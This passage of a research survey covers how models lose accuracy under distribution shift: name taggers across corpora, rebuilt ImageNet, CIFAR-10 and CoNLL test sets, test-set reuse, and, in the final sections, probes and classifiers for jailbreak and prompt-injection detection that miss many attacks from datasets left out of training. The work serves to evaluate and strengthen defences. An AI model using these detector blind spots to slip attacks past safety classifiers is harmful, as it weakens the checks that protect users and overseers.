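Within corpora, the correlation between the two programs' scores is about 0.58, so the memoriser's score accounts for roughly a third of the variation in Stanford NER's. A simpler statistic, the share of a corpus's words that belong to names, correlates about as strongly with Stanford NER's F1, at 0.57. Across corpora, the correlation between the two programs' scores rises to 0.75, but it drops to 0.60 without ACE broadcast news, where both programs score practically zero.

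The paper also proposes a rule for choosing training data. If the memoriser does better with another corpus's names than with the target's own, a real tagger should benefit from the other corpus too. The rule holds for Stanford NER on 15 of the 18 test sets, but the exceptions involve large losses. Anyone who followed it on OntoNotes broadcast news would have chosen the newswire tagger and lost 38 points. The memoriser is a quick first check on a candidate training corpus, but it cannot be used to predict the size of the loss.

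### Coverage of names and contexts

The memoriser keeps only one label for each name. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, used a finer measure, the entity coverage ratio:

ρ(e) = Σₖ (share of e's training mentions with label k) × (share of e's test mentions with label k)

In their example, "Chelsea" is a person in six of ten training mentions and an organisation in four. In the test set, it is a person in three of five mentions and an organisation in two. Its coverage is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A name that always has the same label in both sets has a coverage of 1. A name has a coverage of 0 if it is missing from the training data or occurs there only under other labels.

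Scores differed greatly between the two kinds of names with zero coverage. One of the neural taggers that Fu and colleagues trained on CoNLL-2003 had an F1 of 98.4 on names with full coverage, 87.2 on names it had never seen, and 57.8 on names it had seen only under other labels. Even their best tagger scored 20 points lower on names seen only under other labels than on new ones.

They then trained a tagger on each of seven datasets (CoNLL-2003, the WNUT-2016 tweets and five OntoNotes genres) and tested it on all seven. Each dataset supplied 2,500 samples, and the tagger started from random word representations. Of the 42 combinations in which the training and test data came from different datasets, 34 were collapses. The CoNLL tagger, for example, fell from an F1 of 70.2 on CoNLL data to 12.7 on magazines. These are some of the largest losses in the literature on name tagging, but a tagger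 with so little data and no pretraining has little besides the training names to rely on.

For each pair of datasets, the researchers averaged the coverage ratio over all the test names. They also computed a contextual coverage ratio, which compares the words around names. For each entity type, they took the most frequent two- and three-word phrases near names in both datasets, turned each phrase into a vector with the language model BERT, and averaged the similarity between the vectors, giving more weight to common phrases.

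| Training data | Name coverage | Context coverage | F1 on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast conversation | 0.49 | 0.52 | 43.6 |
| Broadcast news | 0.49 | 0.56 | 35.4 |
| Newswire | 0.34 | 0.90 | 29.3 |
| Magazines | 0.15 | 1.00 | 21.8 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 17.5 |
| WNUT-2016 tweets | 0.21 | 0.11 | 13.8 |

Magazines contain fewer of the names in web text than CoNLL or the tweets do, yet they are better training data for it. Fu and colleagues conclude that training data needs similar contexts as well as shared names. The table supports this, but context coverage alone doesn't explain the results, because broadcast conversation is better training data than magazines even though it has half their context coverage.

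The context measure is rough. By this measure, magazines are closer to web text (1.00) than web text is to itself (0.88). Over all 49 combinations, F1 correlates with name coverage at about 0.90 and with context coverage at about 0.77, but these figures include seven tests on the training dataset's own test portion, where F1 and both coverage measures are high. Without those seven, the correlations drop to 0.62 and 0.43.

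### Fewer familiar names, or worse results on new ones

Taillé and colleagues trained taggers on CoNLL-2003 and tested them on OntoNotes and on WNUT-2017, a collection of tweets and online comments designed to contain new names. They divided the test names into exact matches, which appear in the training set with the same type; partial matches, which share a significant word with a training name of that type; and new names. One tagger used GloVe, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, and another used BERT, whose vectors depend on the rest of the sentence. The table shows their F1 scores.

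| | Exact | Partial | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, on CoNLL | 95.1 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| GloVe, on OntoNotes | 93.7 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| GloVe, on WNUT | 53.9 | 46.3 | 13.3 | 27.1 |
| BERT, on CoNLL | 95.7 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| BERT, on OntoNotes | 95.1 | 82.9 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| BERT, on WNUT | 57.4 | 56.3 | 32.4 | 37.6 |

On WNUT, the GloVe tagger had a relative loss of 70% and the BERT tagger 58%. WNUT is also a hard corpus, since even a BERT tagger trained on it scored only 57.0.

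These scores suggest that the shortage of familiar names explains only a small part of the losses. Exact matches make up 52% of the names in the CoNLL test set and 42% of those in OntoNotes. If the GloVe tagger had kept its CoNLL score in each group and only this mix had changed, its overall F1 would have fallen by about 1 point instead of 12. On WNUT, where only 7% of names are exact matches, by the same calculation the change in mix explains about 7 of the 62 points lost. Nearly all of the loss on OntoNotes came from doing worse on names that were partly or wholly new. The tagger coped with new names in CoNLL, where they make up 28% of the total, but did much worse on new names in other kinds of text.

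The result from Taillé and colleagues seems to contradict that of Augenstein and colleagues, who found that seen names had the largest losses. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies categorized names. Augenstein and colleagues counted a name as seen whatever its training label was, while Taillé and colleagues required the type to match. A name that changes type between corpora is therefore "seen" by the first definition but not an exact match by the second, and Fu and colleagues found that taggers do especially badly on such names. The studies also used different taggers and training corpora, which may explain some of the difference.

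Pretraining helped most on the datasets where remembering names from the training data was least useful. Replacing GloVe with BERT raised F1 on new names by 1 point in CoNLL, 16 in OntoNotes and 19 in WNUT.

### New names in the same sentences

A more direct way to separate memory from context is to change the names and keep the rest of each sentence the same. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, did this with the OntoNotes test set and three widely used taggers trained on OntoNotes. In five versions they replaced every person's name, using the word "Dodo" in one and generated names in the other four. In another version they replaced the names of cities, countries and similar places with Irish ones. The scores are F1 for the type of name they replaced.

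| | Stanza | spaCy | Spark NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original names | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| "Dodo" | 93.0 | 91.5 | 83.0 |
| American names | 88.2 | 92.1 | 90.5 |
| Indian names | 90.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Indian women's names | 90.2 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Thai women's names | 80.8 | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Places, original names | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Irish places | 68.4 | 73.5 | 68.8 |

A tagger that relied only on memorized names would have missed nearly every instance of "Dodo". Stanza's score barely changed, so the rest of the sentence, perhaps with the capital letter, is usually enough to identify a person. But the Thai names lowered every tagger's score by about 10 points or more in the same sentences, so the form of the name matters too.

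Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suspect that the taggers memorise places more than people, partly because more of the words in the original place names appeared in the training data (76%, against 61% for people). The fall of 22 to 27 points for Irish places fits this, but the replacements may have exaggerated it. For a place name of several words, the program generated a suffix for every word after the first, which could produce names that no real place has. Some replacements also clash with the rest of the sentence, as when Galway replaces Beijing in a sentence about Beijing's ring roads.

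A name that is missing from the labelled training set may still have appeared in the unlabelled text used to pretrain the language model. *Practical Named Entity Recognition* (2023), a doctoral thesis, describes the difficulty as one of handling names absent from the training or pretraining data. Good results on common American or Indian names therefore do not show that a tagger could handle names that appeared in neither kind of data.

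### Errors and differences in annotation rules

Differences in annotation rules, which lowered some scores on biomedical text, may also explain part of the loss between OntoNotes and CoNLL. Augenstein and colleagues compared the guidelines for OntoNotes, which has 18 categories, with those for CoNLL, which has four, and found several categories that do not match exactly. For example, OntoNotes has a single category for nationalities, religious groups and political groups. This category partly overlaps with organisations in other schemes but also includes words such as "Danes" and "Muslims". Augenstein and colleagues treated everything in it as not a name, whereas Taillé and colleagues converted it to CoNLL's "miscellaneous". A tagger trained on Augenstein and colleagues' version of OntoNotes learns to ignore political groups, which lowers its recall if CoNLL's annotators marked those groups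 as organisations.

Stanford NER's results fit this account. When trained on OntoNotes newswire and tested on CoNLL's test B, it had 68% precision but only 44% recall. But the corpora also come from different years, and only 35% of the name mentions in CoNLL occur in OntoNotes newswire, so unfamiliar names could have lowered recall too. Separating the causes would require labeling the same text under both sets of rules and scoring the tagger against each version, which none of these studies did.

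Plain labelling mistakes appear to matter much less. Fu and colleagues corrected 65 sentences in the CoNLL test set and 14 in the training set, and the four taggers they retrained gained less than one point each.

Large losses also occur when the annotation rules stay the same. All the genres in OntoNotes follow one set of guidelines, yet when Vajjala and Balasubramaniam trained Stanza only on the news, F1 fell from 89.2 on news to 67.2 on telephone conversations. A version trained on every genre scored 76.7 on those conversations, so harder text explains about 12 of the 22 points, and the lack of telephone conversations in training explains the other 10 or so. The researchers in the previous section also labelled their news and company filings by the same rules, so differences in annotation rules cannot explain the loss there either.

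### Nine sections of one newspaper

Researchers often attribute such losses to a change of "domain", a word that can refer to genre, subject, publisher or period. Agarwal and Nenkova held most of these constant in *Named Entity Recognition in a Very Homogeneous Domain* (2023). They took sentences from the *New York Times* between 1987 and 2007, had them labelled under the CoNLL guidelines, and divided them into nine groups by newspaper desk. They trained a BERT-large model on each group and tested each model on all nine.

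Average F1 was 94.9 within a group and 86.4 across groups. The lowest score was 64.2, for a tagger trained on classified notices and tested on foreign news, a relative loss of 32%. Most of the average loss involved two groups, classifieds and sport. Among the other seven, F1 fell only from 94.9 to 91.5.

Agarwal and Nenkova think sentence structure and ambiguity contribute more to the losses than unseen names do. Their examples include death notices in the classifieds that open with a surname in capitals, such as "WEISER–Joel", and sentences from the sports pages, such as one in which Pollin clashes with Jordan over a labour dispute. A reader who doesn't know basketball could not tell whether those two names belong to people, places or teams. The examples make their view plausible, but they do not publish a breakdown by seen and unseen names that would test it.

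They also trained a tagger on 3,000 sentences from CoNLL-2003, whose articles come from the Reuters news agency. It averaged 86.3 on the *New York Times*, almost exactly the average for a tagger trained on a different section of the same newspaper. On sport it scored 89.7, better than any tagger trained on another section, probably because CoNLL contains a lot of sports news. A shared publisher and genre are therefore a poor guide to whether a tagger will transfer between two texts, and the kinds of sentence the texts have in common are a better one.

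Adding ten sentences from each of the other eight groups to the classifieds training data was enough to supply the missing kinds, and it raised that tagger's F1 on foreign news from 64.2 to 82.6. A tagger trained on 3,000 sentences drawn at random from the whole newspaper averaged 92.4, within 2.5 points of taggers trained separately for each section.

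## Test sets rebuilt by the original recipe

Most of the corpora compared so far differ in genre, period and annotation rules, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a loss in accuracy. A more controlled method is to repeat a benchmark's published collection procedure and run existing classifiers on the new test set. If they do worse, the likely causes are that researchers tuned their models to the old test set over years of use, that the world changed between the two collections, or that the second collection differed slightly from the first.

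Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the loss accordingly. Write A(S) and A(S′) for a classifier's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and A(D) and A(D′) for its accuracy over all the data that each collection could have produced. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

A(S) − A(D) is the *adaptivity gap*, the amount by which tuning to the old test set has inflated the score. A(D) − A(D′) is the *distribution gap*, the effect of systematic differences between the two collections, including any changes over time. A(D′) − A(S′) is sampling error. With 10,000 new examples, its 95% margin is at most about ±1 percentage point.

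### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has very small pictures in ten classes, such as horses and airplanes. The usual version of ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed on both datasets for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets. They took the new CIFAR-10 images from Tiny Images, the collection behind the original dataset, and the new ImageNet images from Flickr uploads from a similar period. They also matched the search terms within each class. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports, for example, that pictures filed under "arabian" make up 1.14% of the new CIFAR-10 set, compared with 1.12% of the original.

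Paid students had labelled the original CIFAR-10, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new images. For ImageNet, workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 images and picked out those that showed a given class, as in the original procedure. The new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet test set, which became known as ImageNetV2, had 10,000.

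The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. The trivial baseline is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet.

| | Old test set | New test set | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 17% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 14% |
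| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 22% |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 31% |

These losses are large for test sets copied so carefully, though none is close to a collapse. On ImageNet, researchers also report how often the correct label is among a model's five best guesses. By this measure, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, a score between those that won the annual ImageNet competition in 2013 and 2014. Recht and colleagues equate the loss to about five years of progress.

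The ranking of the models hardly changed. Their new scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. If later models had improved mainly by tuning to the old images, much of their improvement would have disappeared on the new ones and the slope would be below 1. Recht and colleagues therefore think tuning is unlikely to have caused the drop.

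A slope above 1 does not rule out tuning to the old test set. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if the new images are harder, the best models have less room to improve on the old set than on the new one. This can push the slope above 1 even with some tuning. Recht and colleagues also concede that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged.

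### How often annotators selected an image

Recht and colleagues suspected that the accuracy loss came from small differences in how people chose the images. They measured each image's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. An ordinary photograph of a throne has a higher selection frequency than one in which the throne is hard to make out. They then built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr images and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

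| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original ImageNet images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of images changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The lower accuracy on the matched set, shown in the table above, was still unexplained. Workers selected its images slightly more often than the original ImageNet images, whose average selection rate was 0.71, yet every model did worse on it.

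In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had recruited about ten workers per image, so each measured frequency was a rough estimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of trick coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the few fair coins that land heads every time. These seem identical to the trick coins, but they will still land tails half the time in future flips.

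Flickr images were like the fair coins. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the candidates for the new set had not. If an image from each source had the same measured frequency, the candidate was more likely to be a harder image that happened to get generous workers. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model in which true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates. With n workers per image, the matched set has the distribution

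[n / (n + α + β)] × ImageNet + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] × candidates

If α and β are both 2, ten workers per image produce a mixture of 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered candidates. Forty workers would raise ImageNet's share to 91%, but no finite number of workers would remove the bias completely.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, so the rebuilt images were harder to recognise than the originals. They also found the bias in the original workers' answers. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the models' accuracy loss rose from 12 to 14 points, as expected from this bias.

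They estimated how the models would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. The average loss fell from 11.7 points to 5.7 with a simple reweighting, 4.6 with a standard correction for noise, and 3.6 (± 1.5) with a fitted statistical model. The bias therefore explains at least half of the loss, though the exact share depends on the method. The slope also fell to 1.01 (± 0.09), so there is no longer evidence that better models gained more on the new images, and there is still none that they gained less.

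Despite their disagreement, both teams attribute most of the drop to images that are harder to recognise, and Engstrom and colleagues showed that the rebuilt set contained more of these than its makers intended. Most of the loss on ImageNetV2 therefore comes from harder test images rather than failed transfer. Part of the remaining loss could have a similar cause, since two groups of annotators, years apart, had approved the ImageNet images, while only one group had approved the new images. The choice of annotators probably affects results on CIFAR-10 too. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a second rebuild of the CIFAR-10 test set by different annotators and attributes the shift in both rebuilds to the way people filtered the images.

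### Images with several correct labels

The scoring rule may also explain some of the drop. ImageNet gives each picture one label, so a model that answers "desk" for a picture of a computer on a desk can be marked wrong. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models using newer annotations that list every valid label. About 48% of the images in ImageNetV2 had more than one valid label, compared with 16% in ImageNet.

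With the usual scoring, the models lost 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. A stricter measure was based on whether a model's top guesses covered all the valid labels, with equal weight for each group of images that had the same number of labels. By this measure, the models lost 0 to 6 points.

Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely an artefact of single-label scoring. Their evidence is weaker than it appears, because the labels for the two sets come from different re-annotation projects. If the annotators of ImageNetV2 were more willing to add labels, its images would seem to have more valid answers and models would score higher on it. An earlier study, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, examined 1,000 images from each set and estimated that 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images and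 30.0% of ImageNet images had more than one valid label, a much smaller difference than theirs.

### Overfitting through test reuse

Anyone who tries many models on one test set and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. Suppose a hundred classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their errors independently. On a test set of 10,000 images, the best of them will score about 90.8%. Researchers who then build on the winner and repeat the process can increase this overestimate, a problem known as *adaptive overfitting*. In practice, models trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, so picking the best one inflates its score less.

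The rebuilt image sets cannot show how large the effect is because the images are also different. A cleaner test needs unused data from the original collection. Such data exist for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an official test set of 10,000 images. Its creators had prepared 60,000 test images, but the other 50,000 were lost until *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed them from the original archive. Engstrom and colleagues list this work among the replications that generally found little evidence of adaptive overfitting.

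Competitions on the website Kaggle offer another test. Teams see their scores on a public test set while they work, and the organisers keep a second set private until the end. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites research showing that the public rankings predict the private ones very well, even with thousands of teams.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 settings, such as different learning rates, and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing by test score gave a real advantage on every dataset. But for 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and dataset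 in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no gain, almost always because both methods chose the same setting. The ranking of the models barely changed when all were tuned on the test set.

Researchers try far more than thirty settings over a decade of competition, so this experiment does not put an upper limit on the effect. Still, its result is consistent with the MNIST and Kaggle evidence that test reuse alone rarely produces a large drop.

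### Reuters news from 1996 and 2020

CoNLL-2003 is an older benchmark than either image set. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) rebuilt its test set with recent news to study the effects of time as well as test reuse. Nearly all the original test articles are Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters stories from the same dates in 2020, split them into words with the original program, and drew articles at random until the new set, called CoNLL++, had about as many words as the original (46,587, compared with 46,435).

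The two researchers labelled the articles themselves and mixed in old test articles to check that they were following the original rules. Their labels for the old articles had an F1 of 95.5 against the official ones. On new articles that both labelled, their labels had an F1 of 96.2 against each other. Annotation differences could therefore explain a loss of a few points, but not a large one.

The new set has fewer names than the old one (4,007 versus 5,648), mainly because many of the 1996 articles are tables of sports results full of names. Removing the tables did not affect the findings.

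Liu and Ritter trained more than 20 taggers on the original CoNLL-2003 training data. They used only language models and word vectors trained on text older than the new articles. They ran most taggers five times and averaged the scores. The table shows a selection. The BiLSTM taggers use a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. Flair also uses recurrent networks, and the last four taggers use transformers, the newer design behind BERT.

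| Tagger | Pretraining text up to | F1, 1996 news | F1, 2020 news | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 2014 | 91.00 | 72.57 | −20.3% |
| Stanford NLP | none | 88.28 | 76.58 | −13.3% |
| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF | 2014 | 90.25 | 84.37 | −6.5% |
| Flair | 2014 | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.6% |
| BERT-large | 2018 | 91.77 | 89.93 | −2.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.6% |
| T5-3B | 2019 | 92.59 | 93.21 | +0.7% |
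| LUKE | 2019 | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.1% |

The last column is the relative loss with its sign reversed. Even the worst tagger did not come close to collapsing, and the best did slightly better on articles written 24 years after its labelled training data. LUKE's score on the new set is about as high as the agreement between the two annotators. BERT-large lost 2%, whereas the BERT tagger that Taillé and colleagues trained on CoNLL and tested on tweets and online comments lost 58%. A change in the kind of text seems to affect modern taggers much more than a gap of about 25 years between news articles.

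Unlike on ImageNet, the taggers' scores on the old articles were a poor guide to their scores on the new ones. BiLSTM-CRF and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, both had F1 scores of about 91 on the 1996 articles but were nearly 18 points apart on the 2020 articles. The correlation between old and new scores, calculated from the published results for 20 taggers, is about 0.73, so the old score accounts for only about half of the variation in the new one.

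### Two tests for overfitting to the 1996 articles

Liu and Ritter first applied the same slope test as Recht and colleagues. The line through their results has a slope of 2.729, so a tagger that scored one F1 point higher on the old test set scored on average 2.7 points higher on the new one. They take this as evidence that two decades of work on the same test set did not lead to overfitting.

Much of the slope's steepness comes from a few weak taggers. Without the four that lost the most, the slope calculated from the published scores is about 1.8, which still shows no diminishing returns. But the later taggers also had newer pretraining text and better designs, and these advantages could have outweighed some overfitting.

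Liu and Ritter's other test avoids this problem. They pooled all the CoNLL-2003 articles and divided them at random into new training, development and test sets of the original sizes. If a tagger design had succeeded only because it suited the official test articles, it should do worse on a fresh sample from the same collection. Of the 17 taggers they retrained, 15 did better. BiLSTM-CRF's score rose from 91.00 to 93.30, so test reuse probably doesn't explain its poor score on the 2020 articles.

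Liu and Ritter were able to make only one new split and acknowledge that it may have been an easy one. One reason to suspect this is that the official test articles come almost entirely from three days, so a random split also puts stories from those days in the training data. Shared names and events could then raise the scores and hide a small amount of overfitting, but they are unlikely to hide a loss of 18 points.

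### The age of the pretraining text

Liu and Ritter attribute most of the losses to *temporal drift*, by which they mean the distance in time between the test articles and the unlabelled text used to train a tagger's language model or word vectors. Researchers often use the term for the effect of ageing labelled data, but all the taggers here had the same labelled data from 1996.

Their best evidence comes from retraining Flair and ELMo, two recurrent language models that had learned from news written mostly between 2007 and 2011. They retrained both on a billion words and punctuation marks of news from 2016 to 2019, then trained new taggers as before. ELMo's F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, and its relative loss shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. Flair's loss shrank from 5.6% to 2.7%, partly because its score on the 1996 articles fell. The newer text came from a different collection,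 so it may have differed in more than age.

A similar experiment with RoBERTa gave much weaker results. For each year from 2007 to 2019, Liu and Ritter continued pretraining a separate copy of the model on that year's news, then compared the resulting taggers. Taggers pretrained on more recent news tended to have a better relative change in F1, with a correlation of 0.55. However, all 13 scored between 92.7 and 93.3 on the 2020 articles, and the correlation drops to about 0.3 without the 2019 version. RoBERTa had also already been trained on news up to 2019, and further training on articles from 2007 would not necessarily erase what it had learned.

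The age of the pretraining text cannot fully explain the losses. All four sizes of T5 learned from the same text, collected in April 2019, yet the smallest lost 2.9% on the new articles and the largest gained 0.7%. BiLSTM-CRF and BiLSTM-CNN-CRF both used word vectors from text up to 2014, but one lost three times as much as the other. Liu and Ritter list model size, design and the amount of labelled training data as other factors. When trained on a tenth of the labelled data, Flair lost 9.0% instead of 5.6%, while a smaller version of RoBERTa still showed no loss.

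## Detectors tested on data sources left out of training

Developers often pool several small datasets to train detectors, such as programs that flag hate speech, faked video or attacks on a chatbot. They shuffle the pool and set part of it aside for testing, so the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples. A detector can then score well just by telling the datasets apart.

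### How a shuffled pool inflates the score

Suppose a developer pools two datasets of 1,000 messages each. One consists of e-mails, 900 of them harmful, and the other consists of questions to a chatbot, 100 of them harmful. A classifier that has learned nothing about harm but can tell an e-mail from a question labels every e-mail harmful and every question harmless. It is right 90% of the time on a test set drawn at random from the pooled data.

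The classifier's AUC is also 0.90. In 81% of random pairs of one harmful and one harmless message (0.9 × 0.9), the harmful one is an e-mail and the harmless one a question, and the classifier ranks these pairs correctly. In another 18%, both messages come from the same dataset and get the same score, which counts as half right. Within either dataset the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. On a new dataset of office e-mails, 10% of them harmful, the classifier's accuracy would be 10%, because it would label every e-mail harmful.

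If dataset A were entirely harmful and dataset B entirely harmless, the same classifier would score perfectly on the shuffled test set. A *leave-one-dataset-out test* removes this advantage. The developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this test on detectors of malicious prompts. Malicious prompts ask a language model for harmful content, try to bypass its safety rules (a *jailbreak*), or hide instructions in an e-mail or document that the model is processing (*prompt injection*). The pool had 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. Fomin merged two datasets because they covered nearly the same task, which left 17. Six contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six a mixture.

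The detectors were *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Fomin trained a logistic regression on the 4,096 activations in the last layer at the end of the user's message. The table compares ordinary cross-validation, in which each fifth of the shuffled pool serves once as the test set, with the leave-one-dataset-out test.

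| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 17% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 31% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 34% |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points (the rounded scores for the smallest model imply 16.9). None is a collapse, but these averages are hard to interpret because they are calculated by ranking all the prompts together. The leave-one-dataset-out scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers whose scales may not match. The averages also rise when an attack from one dataset ranks above a harmless question from another, which may be easy to achieve.

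Results for single datasets are more informative. Six of the datasets had official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on the same dataset with one trained without it. The figures are accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, and the relative losses assume that each official test set has the same mix of classes as the rest of its dataset.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Dataset in training | Dataset left out | Relative loss |
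|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 57% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 50% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 14% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 4% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | – |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | – |

The loss on Jayavibhav is a collapse, and the loss on Qualifire is right at the threshold for one. The relative loss has no meaning for Mosscap and Enron, because each contains only one class and always giving the same answer would score 100%. A badly placed decision threshold does not explain the Jayavibhav result, since Fomin found that the best possible threshold would have raised F1 by less than one point. On BIPIA, a set of prompt injections that is 95% malicious, it would have raised F1 by 17 points.

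Detection also depended on the language model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none, even though both probes had near-perfect scores in cross-validation.

### Whether the probes relied on recognising datasets

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that the main probes used, and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The main probes therefore had the information they needed to identify the datasets, but this does not prove that they used it.

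To find features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight w in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset i was missing:

retention = the smallest value of w(without i) / w over all datasets i

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever dataset is left out of training. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed these as shortcuts. The share of shortcuts depends heavily on this cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

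Deleting those 14 features changed the average AUC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features compensated for their loss and does not claim that shortcuts caused the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, although accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of e-mail attacks and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify the dataset apparently also help to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, so a developer cannot simply delete them. Six other remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, changed average accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

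Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because a left-out dataset can contain attacks unlike any in the training data. But detection rates differed widely even for attacks of the same broad kind. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, yet the Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a larger loss with simpler detectors. They split nine collections of prompts in two ways, once at random and once by source, with four collections for training and the other five for testing. On the random split, the best classifier based on word and character frequencies performed about as well as a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters. On the split by source, every frequency-based classifier had an F1 below 0.43.

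F1 fell even though the change in class balance should have raised it. Malicious prompts made up 55% of the random test set and 97% of the test set split by source, on which a program that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.98. The classifiers labelled 72% of the new attacks benign with high confidence. The drop may be partly due to a difference in what counted as an attack. The test collections included AdvBench and HarmBench, which Fomin classes as harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. A classifier that had learned to recognise the elaborate wording of jailbreaks might well treat a plainly worded harmful request as harmless.

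### Near-zero accuracy on sets with one class

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reported some of the largest losses for detectors of this kind. They trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a set of instructions for chatbots, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. All 14 probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. On three unfamiliar datasets, they reported accuracy drops of 15 to 99 percentage points, and one probe's accuracy on HarmBench was zero.

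Of the three test sets, Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. Accuracy on a harmful set is the share of prompts that the probe flags, so it can be zero even if the probe scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one, as long as all the scores fall below the threshold. Random guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy near zero suggests that the probe consistently labels harmful prompts as harmless.

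In the published table, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on the harmful sets but by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, where many of the losses were smaller than the stated minimum of 15. Comparing how often a probe flagged prompts in each set partly checks whether the threshold was the only problem.

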